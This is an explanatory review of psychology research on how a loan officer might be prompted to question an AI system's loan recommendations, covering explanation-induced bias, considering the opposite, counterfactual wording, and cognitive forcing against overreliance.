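An explanation can also sustain a belief after the evidence for it has gone. In *Perseverance of Social Theories*, Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) had Stanford students read about a successful and an unsuccessful firefighter and see how each had answered a test of willingness to take risks. The successful firefighter was the risk-taker for half of the students and the cautious one for the other half.

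In the second of their two experiments, some students wrote an explanation of the pattern, and the researchers then told them that both cases were fictitious. Others learned this without having explained anything, and the rest neither explained the pattern nor learned that the cases were fictitious. All the students then estimated how often good and bad firefighters would choose the risky option on five new questions. The table shows the percentage they predicted for good firefighters minus the percentage they predicted for bad ones:

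| | Successful man took risks | Successful man was cautious | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not learn that the cases were fictitious | 42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
| Explained the pattern, then learned | 37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |
| Learned without having explained | 26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |

After students learned that the cases were fictitious, about 84% of the gap remained among those who had explained the pattern, compared with about 45% among those who had not. These percentages are rough because each figure in the first two columns comes from only ten students, but explaining had a significant effect when the researchers combined this measure with two others.

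The students understood what the researchers had told them and could describe it accurately, but they still felt that the relationship was true. One student who had read about a successful risk-taker warned the researchers that their experiment would fail, because nobody could be convinced of the opposite.

Anderson and colleagues think that an explanation becomes independent of the evidence that prompted it. In their first experiment, students who had written a general causal account, for example that saving lives requires risks, held on to their beliefs more than students who had only restated the two cases. The second experiment found a weaker relationship in the same direction, but it could have been due to chance.

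This matters at a bank because officers reuse their theories. Suppose an officer explains that an applicant is a bad risk because people who frequently change jobs don't keep commitments. The bank then discovers that the job changes belong in someone else's file. She will correct the file, but she may still believe the theory when she reads the next application.

To counter the bias, Anderson and colleagues suggested having people either explain the opposite relationship after the evidence has been discredited or list reasons for both relationships before they see any evidence. According to Hirt and Markman, Anderson later found that both approaches reduced the bias.

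### Asking for reasons on the other side

In 1984, Lord, Lepper and Preston gave the first of these remedies its usual name, "considering the opposite". In one of their experiments, people with firm views on capital punishment read studies of whether it deters murder. The researchers told some of them to keep asking themselves whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had found the opposite. This made people less biased in favour of studies that supported their own side, whereas telling people to be unbiased did not help. The officer could similarly ask herself whether she would think the same facts were enough if the system had recommended approval.

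Motivation may sometimes prevent bias too. Hirt and Markman cite a 1995 experiment by Schuette and Fazio in which people expected their judgements to be compared with experts' and expected to justify them to other participants. These people showed no bias, even though nobody had asked them to consider the opposite.

In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) studied professionals who had just heard someone else's opinion, a situation closer to the officer's. Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to move towards a number they have recently considered, and it persists even when they know about it and are offered a prize for accuracy. An experimenter showed a ten-year-old Opel to 60 German car mechanics and dealers, told each of them that he thought it should sell for either 2,800 or 5,000 marks, and asked what it was worth. He also told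 half of them that a friend considered his figure too low or too high, and asked them for arguments against his figure.

The experts who gave no counterarguments valued the car at 3,563 marks on average after hearing the high figure and 2,520 after hearing the low one, a difference of 1,043 marks. Among those who argued against the figure, the difference was 347 marks, so the anchor's effect was about two-thirds smaller. Some of the reduction may be due to the friend's opinion, which gave the experts a second view to consider.

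Arguing against the suggested price helped partly because both prices were wrong. An independent expert had estimated that a dealer would buy the car for 3,300 marks and sell it for 4,500, and the researchers deliberately chose prices outside that range. Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge that considering the opposite can distort a judgement that was initially accurate. If a loan system is usually right, an officer who argues against its decisions would often risk distorting an accurate judgement.

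Their second experiment makes that risk clearer. They asked 31 students to estimate the chances of political events, such as Chancellor Kohl winning the next German election, after considering a supposedly random figure of 20% or 80%. Some then listed three arguments that the event would happen, some listed three that it would not, and others listed none. These are their average estimates, in standard deviations above or below the mean:

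| Figure considered | Arguments that it would happen | No arguments | Arguments that it would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.89 | 0.37 | −0.26 |
| 20% | 0.12 | −0.39 | −0.67 |

Students' estimates moved in the direction they had argued, and the difference between the two rows did not change reliably. Even students who had seen 80%, and had presumably already thought of reasons why the event would happen, gave even higher estimates when asked to write some down. Asking an officer why a refusal is right could similarly strengthen the effect of the recommendation, while asking why it is wrong could counteract it. Both effects could occur without the officer noticing whether the system has made a mistake.

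### Explaining more than one outcome

Hirt and Markman tested whether people need to consider the exact opposite or whether considering any other possibility is enough. They first gave 307 students the firefighter task, with the cases balanced to show no relationship between taking risks and success. Students explained why the relationship might be positive, why it might be negative, why there might be none, or two of these in turn. They then rated the relationship from 1 (highly negative) to 13 (highly positive).

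Students who explained nothing gave an average rating of 8.24. Explaining only a negative relationship lowered this to 5.87, and explaining only a positive one raised it to 10.12. When students explained two possibilities, their average was between 8.24 and 8.93, regardless of which two they explained or in what order. They were as confident in their ratings as everyone else, so the second explanation had not simply confused them.

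This result is less encouraging for the bank in one respect, because explaining a second possibility undid the harm of explaining the first but didn't make students more open-minded than those who had explained nothing. When asked for their reasons, students who had explained two possibilities mentioned an average of 1.58 possible relationships, compared with 1.55 among those who had explained none and 1.29 among those who had explained one. The officer may have more to gain than the students did, because the system's recommendation has already given her one possibility to focus on, as the customer's price did for the car experts.

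In their second study, Hirt and Markman gave 548 students statistics about two fictional football teams that were about to play each other. Students who explained a convincing win for one team favoured that team in their predictions. The bias disappeared if they also explained a second result, even a narrower win for the same team. These students still mostly remembered facts that favoured the team whose wins they had explained, but their memories no longer predicted their judgements. This counts against the idea that people are biased by the facts they recall most easily, and fits better with Koehler's view that a second explanation makes people drop the assumption behind the first.

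The third study found a limit. In the early summer of 1993, 115 baseball fans estimated the chance that the Montreal Expos would win their seven-team division. Most first explained why the Expos might win, and many of these then explained how another team might:

| What they explained | Estimated chance of an Expos win |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| Expos | 69% |
| Expos, then St. Louis Cardinals | 45% |
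| Expos, then Chicago Cubs | 51% |
| Expos, then another team of their choice | 45% |
| Expos, then Florida Marlins | 64% |

The Marlins were playing their first season, and new teams usually do very badly. Explaining how the Marlins might win did not significantly reduce the bias, and fans who did so were about as confident in their predictions for the Expos as those who had considered only the Expos. By contrast, fans who explained a win for the Cardinals or the Cubs also raised their ranking of a team they had not been asked about, the Philadelphia Phillies. The Phillies were already leading the division and went on to win it. Hirt and Markman conclude that a believable alternative prompts people to look for others.

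Suppose an AI system recommends refusing a loan to an applicant with no income and three recent defaults. Approval seems implausible, so a loan officer who has to explain why the refusal is wrong will probably write a weak explanation and become more confident in the refusal. That is fine in this case because the refusal is right. But approval may also seem implausible when the system is wrong, because the application form is missing the fact that would make approval plausible. The officer would then become more confident in a mistake.

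### When reasons are hard to find

A bank might try to make the question more effective by demanding a long list of objections. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, reported that this can strengthen the original view. They used hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once one knows it. In their second experiment, 79 students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Most of them learned who had won, and some of these then listed either two or ten ways in which the other side could have won. Finally they estimated how probable they would have thought the actual outcome if nobody had told them:

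- Students who did not learn the outcome gave the side they rated a 48% chance.
- Those who learned it but listed nothing gave the winner 58%.
- Those who had to list two alternatives gave the winner 54%, which was not reliably different from 58%.
- Those who had to list ten gave the winner 68%.

Students asked to list ten alternatives listed nearly nine on average, so they had far more reasons to doubt the outcome than those who listed two, but they also found the task much harder. Sanna and colleagues argue that people take difficulty as a sign that few good reasons exist, which is known as the ease-of-retrieval effect. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, Sanna and Schwarz reported that the backfire did not occur when people blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge. By that logic, an experienced officer who can't think of an objection may be more likely to conclude that there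 isn't one than a trainee, who may blame her own inexperience.

There are two reasons to treat these findings cautiously. First, Sanna resigned from the University of Michigan after another psychologist found odd statistical patterns in his work. Retraction Watch's *Retraction eight appears for social psychologist Lawrence Sanna* reports a series of retractions, including that of a paper on the feeling of ease in judgements of the past, but Retraction Watch's reports do not name the 2002 paper. Second, the broader ease-of-retrieval effect is disputed. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) contrasts a 2018 meta-analysis, which found an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations after correcting for publication bias, with a large, nationally representative study that failed to reproduce a classic ease-of-retrieval experiment, although the other 11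 experiments in the same project replicated.

The bank can choose a sensible number without settling this dispute. Asking for one or two objections takes less of the officer's time than asking for ten, and avoids the backfire if it is real. It also gives her less reason to pad the list with objections she doesn't believe.

### What children learn from right and wrong answers

Robert Siegler's research with children supports asking about both right and wrong answers, although his aim was to help them learn. In a 1995 study, he showed five-year-olds rows of objects and asked whether rearranging a row changed how many it contained. All the children found out whether their answers were correct. Those who also explained how the experimenter knew the correct answer improved more than those who explained their own answers, which were often wrong.

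Siegler (2002) gave older children problems such as 3 + 4 + 5 = __ + 5. A common mistake is to write 12, the sum of the numbers before the equals sign. Some children explained why correct answers were correct, while others also explained why incorrect answers were incorrect. Those who explained both learned more. Siegler interpreted this to mean that children often know several methods, and that understanding why a wrong method fails makes them less likely to return to it.

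Siegler told the children which answers were right, but the officer has to judge for herself whether the system is right, so his results apply better to training than to live decisions. A bank could show officers old loans with known outcomes, along with the system's predictions, and have them explain why the system was right about some borrowers and wrong about others. Because they would know the outcomes, they would never have to defend an error. The bank would need to use loans it had approved, because it never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

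### The three questions in the loan case

Suppose the system refuses two applicants who look alike on paper. Each wants $20,000, has a modest income and has changed jobs twice in a year. The first would default. The second would repay, because his latest job change was a promotion that the form doesn't mention. The predictions below extrapolate from experiments without AI advice:

| Question | Refusal is right (he would default) | Refusal is wrong (he would repay) |
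|---|---|---|
| Why is it right? | She thinks of the size of the loan and the job changes, and accepts the refusal more confidently. | She thinks of the same facts, and accepts the mistake more confidently. |
| Why is it wrong? | She finds only a weak excuse and accepts the refusal, or talks herself into approving a bad loan. | She wonders whether the job changes were promotions, and may phone him and find out. |
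| Why might it be right, and why might it be wrong? | She sees the case for each side and has to compare them. | She has a reason to check the job changes, but also a reason to leave the refusal alone. |

Asking why the refusal is right is the least promising choice for a live decision. The officer can answer equally well for both applicants, so her answer doesn't help her tell them apart. Asking would also make her accept more of the system's advice. That raises accuracy if the system is usually right, but the bank could get the same result more easily by telling her to accept the advice.

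If the bank asks why the refusal is wrong, the question presupposes an error, but a system that is right 90% of the time makes one in only one case out of ten. Suppose the officer would otherwise accept every recommendation, and the question leads her to overrule 10% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. In 100 cases, she would correct four errors and create nine. To correct as many errors as she creates, she would have to overrule wrong recommendations at nine times the rate of correct ones. With a system that is right 70% of the time, a little over twice the rate would be enough.

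Such a calculation also leaves out the risk that officers will stop taking the question seriously. An officer who keeps having to find fault with sound recommendations could start writing "income may rise" each time, even when the system is wrong.

The question could still work if people think of objections more easily when the system is wrong. The car experts' answers give some support for this. They produced an average of 2.67 arguments against the high price but only 1.33 against the low one, which was closer to what they thought the car was worth. However, this shows only that people find more objections to a figure they already disagree with. The two applicants look identical on the form, so the officer would find the same objections to both refusals. She can tell the applicants apart only if an objection leads her to look for new information, such as the reason for the job changes.

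Asking for both sides has the best support for a live decision. It doesn't tell the officer which answer to expect, and in Hirt and Markman's experiments, explaining two plausible outcomes removed the bias from explaining one. It takes longer, though, and she might write both explanations and then accept the recommendation just as she would have without them. The system could save her time by supplying the opposing argument, but she would then be reading that explanation instead of writing it.

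The bank should also avoid accidentally asking for only one side. The question "Is the refusal right or wrong, and why?" lets the officer choose a side first and then explain only that one. If she starts by agreeing with the system, which is likely when it is usually right, she will explain only why the refusal is right. A form that requires her to fill in a separate box for each side before she records her decision would prevent this.

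## Wording the question so that people consider how things could have been otherwise

A loan officer asked to explain why a refusal is right and why it is wrong can answer both questions by describing the applicant as he is. She might write "amount high for income" for the first and "no missed payments" for the second without imagining a different applicant, loan or decision. If the bank wants her to imagine these alternatives, it has to word the question so that she can't easily answer it without doing so.

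Most research on how people imagine alternatives concerns accidents, games and moral judgements. Fewer experiments involve AI systems, and in most of those, people read counterfactuals that the researchers supplied. There is much less evidence about people producing their own counterfactuals, which is a different task. The psychologist Ruth Byrne took part in a large share of this research, so it comes from fewer independent groups than the number of experiments might suggest.

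### How people build a counterfactual

*Imaginative Thought* (Byrne, 2026) describes how people imagine that something could have turned out differently. They represent what happened, change that representation by adding or deleting something, and compare the two versions. The officer might start with an applicant who was refused $20,000, change the amount to $12,000, and compare the refusal with the approval she would expect. She has to keep both applications in working memory, ignore the real one while she thinks through the imagined one, and then switch back. In one of Byrne's studies, about a third of six-year-olds couldn't yet do this with a simple story about a girl's reason for writing.

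Adults understand other people's counterfactuals quickly. In an eye-tracking experiment, people listened to a story about a flower shop while looking at pictures. When they heard "if there had been roses, there would have been lilies", they looked at a picture of roses and lilies and then, within a few hundred milliseconds, at the same picture crossed out. Their gaze then went back and forth between the two. People who heard "if there are roses, then there are lilies" mostly looked at the picture that wasn't crossed out.

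*How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) applies this finding to explanations. When people read that someone got high marks because he had extra time, they think at first of one possibility. When they read that he would have got high marks if he had had extra time, they think of two possibilities, the imagined success and the actual failure. The second sentence therefore gives them more information but takes more mental effort.

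The eye-tracking evidence comes from people who were listening, whereas the officer would be writing. Still, she can complete "The system refused him because…" by copying a fact from the form, but she would find it hard to complete "The system would have approved him if…" without imagining a different application.

### What "why" leaves out

Some philosophers would expect asking "why" to be enough to make people consider alternatives. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, take up the idea that explaining means asking and answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different. On this view, a loan officer who says that the system refused a loan because the amount was high implies that it might have approved a smaller one.

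But people usually don't state the alternative. Byrne describes a 2006 study by McEleney and Byrne, who asked people to write a diary entry about a fictional series of events without telling them to explain anything. People wrote sentences like "I didn't make new friends because I didn't go to my neighbour's party" far more often than "I would have made new friends if I had gone to my neighbour's party". Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, give the ratio as about two to one.

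The two forms can also differ in content. Deighan and Byrne (2025) asked people to imagine a friend who could win chocolates by multiplying two numbers in her head within 30 seconds. She chose one of two sealed envelopes and got a sum like 67 × 83, when the other envelope held one like 7 × 3. She failed. The researchers then asked people to complete the best explanation the friend could give:

- **"It wouldn't have happened if…"** People mostly wrote that she had chosen the other envelope, which was the one thing in her control.
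- **"It happened because…"** People mentioned things outside her control as often as things within it. They wrote that she had only 30 seconds, that she couldn't use pen and paper, or that she wasn't good at mathematics.

In an older example, a drunk driver hits a man driving home by an unusual route. People say that the drunk driver caused the crash, but that it wouldn't have happened if the man had taken his usual route.

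Despite these results, people asked "why" may still consider alternatives. Byrne thinks that people imagine alternatives for both causal explanations and counterfactuals but choose among them differently. For a causal explanation they choose a strong cause that tends to go with the outcome, and for a counterfactual they choose whatever is easiest to replace. An officer who writes "because the amount was high" may therefore have thought about a smaller loan, but the bank can't tell from her answer. It can tell if she has to finish a sentence that begins "The system would have approved him if…".

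A counterfactual stem also has a drawback. The friend would have won if she had chosen the other envelope, but she couldn't have known that, and knowing it now won't help her choose next time. The time limit and the lack of a pen better explain why the sum was hard. Likewise, an officer who writes that the system would have approved the applicant if he had applied before changing jobs may be right, but may have overlooked that he is asking for half a year's pay. If the bank wants both the main cause and an alternative, it should ask for both.

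### What people choose to change

People tend to alter the same few things when they imagine alternatives. They change events that someone controlled, as with the envelope, and replace exceptional events with normal ones, as with the route home. They change actions more often than failures to act. For example, people expect someone who lost money by switching her shares to another company to feel more regret than someone who lost money by keeping hers.

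People also tend to imagine a change to the most recent of several unconnected events. In an example from *Counterfactual thinking the temporal order effect* (Walsh and Byrne, 2004), two players win only if they pick cards of the same colour. If the first picks black and the second picks red, either could have changed the result, but people tend to imagine the second player choosing differently. *A counterfactual explanation for recency effects in double prevention scenarios* suggests that recency can affect judgements of what caused an outcome because people more readily imagine alternatives to recent events.

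These tendencies depend partly on the task. In McEleney and Byrne's study, people who thought of counterfactuals unprompted changed normal events as often as exceptional ones. People prefer to change exceptional events when researchers direct them to think counterfactually, as the bank would.

Warren and colleagues also point out that when people imagine how an accident could have been avoided, they don't spontaneously change continuous quantities such as time or speed. This is especially relevant to lending because much of a loan application consists of continuous quantities, including the loan amount and the applicant's income and existing debt.

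The officer's applicant has changed jobs twice in a year. The second change is likely to be the first thing she imagines otherwise, because it was recent, unusual among applicants and probably his choice. None of this means the system gives it much weight. A model trained on past loans weights a job change by how well it predicted default in those loans, and the loan amount and income may affect the decision far more. She could then write a natural counterfactual about something that made no difference to the refusal.

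### The smallest change that would reverse the decision

Whether a counterfactual about the system is true does not depend on how natural it sounds. Let *f* be the system, *x* the application it received and *x′* an altered version of that application. Then *x′* is a valid counterfactual if the system decides it differently:

f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Many altered applications will meet this condition, so machine learning researchers usually look for the smallest change. If *d*(*x*, *x′*) measures how far *x′* is from *x*, the best counterfactual is the valid *x′* with the lowest *d*.

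Suppose the bank's system uses three features: annual income *I* and loan amount *A*, both in thousands of dollars, and the number of job changes in the past year, *J*. It calculates

score = I − 2A − 5J

and approves the loan if the score is zero or more. The applicant earns $40,000, wants $20,000 and has changed jobs twice, so his score is 40 − 40 − 10 = −10 and the system refuses him. To measure the size of a change, count $5,000 of the loan, one job change or $2,500 of income as one step each. The officer might complete "The system would have approved him if…" in any of these ways:

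| Her answer | New score | Decision | Size | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "…he had asked for $15,000." | 40 − 30 − 10 = 0 | Approve | 1 step | Valid, and the smallest change that works |
| "…he had changed jobs only once." | 40 − 40 − 5 = −5 | Refuse | 1 step | Invalid |
| "…he had asked for $5,000 and stayed in one job." | 40 − 10 − 0 = 30 | Approve | 5 steps | Valid, but needlessly large |

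The psychology would lead us to expect the invalid answer, because that answer undoes the most recent job change. It also contains a true semi-factual: the system would have refused him even if he had changed jobs only once. The needlessly large answer is true but not very informative, because it doesn't show that the amount alone would have been enough, or that he was only $5,000 away from approval.

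Which change is smallest depends on how the bank measures it. If each $1,000 of the loan counted as one step, reducing the loan to $15,000 would take five steps. Removing both job changes would take two and would also bring the score to zero, so it would become the best counterfactual even though the system had not changed. A bank that marks an officer's answer against the "smallest" change should therefore make sure its units make sense to her.

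Real systems are rarely as simple as this, so computers search for counterfactuals. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, describe an influential method that looks for the *x′* that minimises

(p(x′) − p*)² + λ‖x − x′‖₁

Here *p*(*x′*) is the probability that the system assigns to the other decision, *p** is the target probability, and the last term adds up the changes to the input. The number λ sets how much weight the search gives to keeping those changes small. Warren and colleagues used a simpler procedure. They moved one feature at a time in fixed steps until the decision flipped, and if it never did, they tried another case.

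A bank could check the officer's answers by running the altered application through the system. She would learn within seconds whether the system would have approved it.

She still might not learn whether the refusal was right. The refusal at $20,000 could be sensible or mistaken even if the system would approve $15,000. A counterfactual about the system can help her judge this if it reveals a bad reason for the decision. For example, if the system would have approved the same man at an address two streets away, she has grounds to distrust the refusal. But people don't readily think of changing an address, so she might find this out only if the bank suggested that she try it.

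### When people read counterfactuals

Much more research has tested counterfactuals as provided explanations. Warren and colleagues had 127 people use a simulated app that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving, based on weight, gender, units drunk, drinking time and whether the person had eaten. People predicted the app's decision in 40 cases and saw the correct answer after each one. One group also read a counterfactual, for example that 3 units instead of 4 would have kept John under the limit. Another read a causal explanation ("John is over the limit because he drank 4 units"), and a third read only the decision. They then predicted 40 more decisions without any help. The table gives their accuracy over both rounds and their total scores on two questionnaires:

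| What people read | Accuracy | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.83 | 26.15 |
| Causal explanation | 61.4% | 22.79 | 20.21 |
| Decision only | 59.0% | 25.86 | 23.12 |

People who read counterfactuals predicted significantly better than those who saw only the decision, but not significantly better than those who read causal explanations. They were clearly more satisfied than the causal group and trusted the app more. The thesis *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024), which covers three experiments with 127, 136 and 211 people, also concludes that counterfactuals are slightly better than causal explanations and that users prefer them.

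People also predicted better when the researchers directed them to gender than to weight, drinking time or units of alcohol, whatever explanations they had read. With practice, they improved on gender and on whether the person had eaten, but not on the continuous features. People therefore seem to have trouble both thinking of continuous features and using them. The officer may find it easier to learn that the system penalises self-employed applicants than how it weighs income against loan size.

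Celar and Byrne used a similar alcohol app, along with an invented app that judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. In their first experiment, 177 people read 16 decisions with explanations and then predicted 16 new ones. They rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causal explanations but predicted equally well with either. They were right 66% of the time about alcohol, a familiar subject, and 56% about chemicals. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

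In the second experiment, 173 people had to decide for themselves whether they would drive or handle the chemical. This is closer to the officer's task, and here counterfactuals did produce more accurate decisions overall. They helped more than causal explanations when it was safe to go ahead, but less when it wasn't. Celar and Byrne suggest that people benefit from whichever explanation mentions the danger. The counterfactual does so in a safe case, by saying that an empty stomach would have put the drinker over the limit, and the causal explanation does so in a dangerous case, by saying that an empty stomach did put him over. If so, the counterfactual wording may matter less than what the explanation draws attention to.

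Two further experiments, with 184 and 186 people, used apps that were always wrong. Counterfactuals had no advantage over causal explanations in either experiment, but people resisted the errors better when they knew the subject. When they made their own decisions, they agreed with the wrong app 43% of the time about alcohol, the more familiar subject, and 53% of the time about chemicals. Celar and Byrne acknowledge that an app that is always wrong is unrealistic, but the result suggests that the officer's knowledge of lending would protect her better from the system's mistakes than a counterfactual explanation of them.

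Counterfactuals can also persuade. Byrne reports experiments with a well-known problem about a disease that is expected to kill 600 people. One programme will certainly save 200 people. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the certain option, but they tend to choose the gamble when the same options are described in terms of deaths. The researchers told people who had made the typical choice that an AI system, or a human expert, recommended the other one:

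| Who recommended the opposite choice | Share who switched |
|---|---|
| AI system, no explanation | About one-fifth to one-quarter |
| AI system, with a counterfactual explanation | About one-third to nearly one-half |
| Human expert | About half |

*How People Understand Causal and Counterfactual Explanations* (Dai, 2025) reports five experiments on whether people switch from their own choice to an AI's recommendation. Without an explanation, the rate of switching was low, which Dai sees as a sign of reluctance to follow algorithms. People switched more often when given a counterfactual explanation, for example that outcomes in previous cases would have been worse under the programme they had chosen. The matching causal explanation, that outcomes had been good because of the programme the AI recommended, didn't seem to have this effect.

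Byrne suggests that participants had noticed that 200 people would live but not that 400 would die, and that the counterfactual helped them consider both. That would improve their thinking, but it isn't evidence that they made better decisions. Both programmes save 200 people on average (⅓ × 600 = 200), so nobody corrected an error by switching. If a counterfactual also makes an officer more willing to follow the system when it is wrong, it will increase overreliance.

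### When people produce their own

People find it difficult to produce their own counterfactuals. Warren and colleagues cite a study of sales forecasts in which people were less accurate at coming up with a change that would alter a model's output than at predicting the output from the features. In another study they cite, even judging whether a given change would alter a system's recommendation took people longer, felt harder and led to more mistakes than predicting the recommendation. The officer would therefore need to know the system fairly well before her counterfactuals about it were very useful.

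Delaney and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of what counterfactuals people produce. They trained an image classifier on handwritten digits and picked 50 that it had misread. Forty-two computer science students saw each digit on a screen with a message identifying the error, such as a 5 labelled as a 3. They then drew or erased parts of the image to help the program label it correctly. Half were told to make the smallest changes that would do this. Four computer methods produced counterfactuals for the same images.

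The students changed the images much more than three of the four methods did. Students told to make the smallest possible changes altered less than the others, but still more than the methods. The students' edits generally seemed to work. On one measure of the classifier's confidence, their combined edits scored 0.94 out of a maximum of 1, while the four methods scored between 0.33 and 0.66. In the terms of the loan example, the students produced valid but needlessly large counterfactuals.

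In a pilot with five students and 30 quick sketches, when the program mistook a helicopter for a mushroom, the students drew in rotor blades, while the computer methods altered a few pixels in ways that were hard to see. The students seem to have considered what a helicopter looks like rather than what the program needed to recognise one. In effect, they explained the answer, although the task could also have called for explaining the system.

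Delaney and colleagues regard the students' edits as the better explanations and criticise computer methods for not resembling them. That is reasonable if the aim is to give people explanations they find natural, but an answer like the rotor blades would not help an officer learn where the system's cutoff is. If she answered in the same way, she would describe an ideal borrower, with a small loan and a steady job, whom the system would approve, and she would still not know that $15,000 would have been enough.

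The students also knew from the start that the program was wrong and what the right label was. The experiment therefore shows what kind of alternatives people produce for an AI system's errors, but it can't show whether producing them helps people notice the errors.

### Alternatives come quickly, and they can excuse

Experiments on moral judgement by Tepe and Byrne (2022) suggest that people can consider an alternative without stopping to think. Participants read about acts such as an airline passenger demanding that a stewardess move a Muslim passenger to another seat, and rated how morally acceptable each was from 0 to 100. Their ratings were typically between 5 and 10. They then completed the sentence "It would be morally acceptable if…", for example by supposing that the other passenger had been rude or threatening, and rated the act again. Their ratings rose to around 45 or 50, although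 they had learned nothing new.

In the first experiment, with 186 people, those who had only 20 seconds to read the description and write their answer raised their ratings about as much as those with no time limit. Ratings didn't reliably change among people who wrote a short title for each act instead, so the rise wasn't just a result of answering twice. In later experiments, people wrote a quick answer and then had unlimited time to think about alternatives. This raised their ratings further, but they mostly elaborated on the circumstance they had already thought of rather than looking for a different one.

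The researchers usually asked for the second rating in light of the circumstances people had just written down, so someone who had imagined a threatening passenger may have been rating a different act. In the last experiment, the researchers therefore repeated the original description and asked 120 students to judge that behaviour again, and their ratings still rose.

Byrne concludes that this kind of imagination doesn't seem to need much effortful reflection. The time limit alone doesn't establish this, because Type 2 thinking can be quick. Twenty seconds is little time to read and write but may be enough to think, and the researchers didn't occupy people's working memory by giving them something to memorise. The experiments do show that when an officer writes a counterfactual in the box, the bank can't take it as evidence that she thought for long or considered more than one possibility.

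An imagined alternative can also excuse a decision. An officer who completes "Refusing him would be fair if…" might write that he could be hiding other debts. Nothing on the form suggests this, but the refusal may now seem more acceptable to her. *Motivated counterfactual thinking and moral inconsistency* (2024) argues more broadly that people use imagined alternatives to condemn some actions and condone others. In one of its examples, a contractor reassures herself that she could have cheated her client by more than she did. Celar and Byrne similarly note that people use counterfactuals to defend their past actions in settings from political debate to accident reports. An officer who has already decided to accept the recommendation could do the same.

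### Wordings the bank could use

The best wording depends on whether the bank wants the officer to learn how the system works or to judge a particular refusal. The suggestions below are extrapolations from this research, since none of the experiments tested them with people deciding whether to accept an AI system's advice.

To help her learn the system, the bank could have her complete "The system would have approved him if…" with the smallest single change needed. Delaney and colleagues' results suggest that this instruction would make the changes she names smaller, though not as small as they could be. The bank could also choose the feature for her by asking "What income would he have needed for approval?" In the invented example, the answer is $50,000. This question would direct her to a continuous quantity she might otherwise ignore and give her a number to test against the system. It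 would also be harder to answer, so it suits training better than busy periods.

For a live decision, "Refusing him would be a mistake if…" is more useful, because it directs her attention to the applicant rather than the system's cut-off. She might write "if the second job change was a promotion", which she can check. But Tepe and Byrne's findings imply that just writing this could make approval seem more reasonable, whether or not there was a promotion. The bank should follow it with "How could you find out?" and have her call to check before she decides. If she can't find out, she should at least know that she imagined the promotion and has no evidence for it.

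Semi-factuals are useful when an officer already has a favourite explanation. In an experiment that Byrne describes, a runner took a painkiller, suffered side effects and narrowly lost a race. People gave the painkiller a stronger causal role if another one without side effects had been available, and a weaker role if the other one would have had the same side effects. An officer who is sure that job changes explain the refusal could complete "The system would have refused him even if…" and then test her answer. In the example, she would find that the system still refuses him when one job change is removed, but approves him when both are. That would correct her if she thought a single job change had made the difference, and keep her from concluding that job changes don't matter.

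The tense probably matters less. Dai compared explanations of how things could have turned out differently in the past with explanations of how they could turn out differently in future, and found that both helped people understand an AI app equally well. Participants read these explanations instead of writing their own, but the study gives the bank no reason to prefer "would have approved him if he had asked for less" to the simpler "would approve him if he asked for less".

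## Choosing when to ask, and on which decisions

Once the bank has worded its question, it has to choose when the loan officer sees it and for which applications. It could ask before she knows what the system recommends, after she sees the recommendation, or after she records her decision. The timing affects what she can explain and how explaining might mislead her:

| When the bank asks | What she can explain | Main risk |
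|---|---|---|
| Before she sees the recommendation | Her own view of the applicant | She grows attached to that view and rejects good advice |
| After she sees it, but before she decides | Why refusal might be right or wrong, or what led the system to recommend it | The recommendation has already influenced what she notices |
| After she decides | Her own decision | She defends it |

The main experiments on timing involve AI advice, but they varied when people saw the advice and didn't ask anyone to write an explanation. Research on people who expect to justify their views is more relevant to written explanations, though little of it involves automated advice.

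### Making people pause before they accept advice

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, where examples include checklists, pauses before a diagnosis and asking a doctor to rule out an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forms of it with AI advice. The 199 participants saw photographs of meals and were asked to remove the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from each, then choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. They made each choice from a list of about ten. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave the carbohydrate saved and the similarity in flavour as reasons. In a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate.

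Some people saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, in one version with a note of the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The three forcing designs held them back:

- **On demand:** people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- **Update:** people made both choices alone, then saw the suggestion and could change their minds.
- **Wait:** people saw a message for 30 seconds saying that the AI was processing the image, and then the suggestion.

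Others had no AI help. Each person tried two designs, with 12 scored meals for each. The table shows how often people chose correctly:

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Ingredient to remove, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Both choices, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Both choices, when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

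When people chose which ingredient to remove, forcing reduced how often they followed the AI's mistakes from 64% to 48%. For the complete decision, the rate fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance. Even with forcing, people did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people who had no AI.

Forcing also did not improve accuracy across all meals. The AI was wrong about a quarter of them, so the averages imply that people chose the right ingredient to remove in about 72% of the other meals when they saw the advice immediately, and about 67% with forcing. These rough figures suggest that people who resisted more bad advice also lost some of the benefit of good advice. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show whether a button, a first decision or a delay works best.

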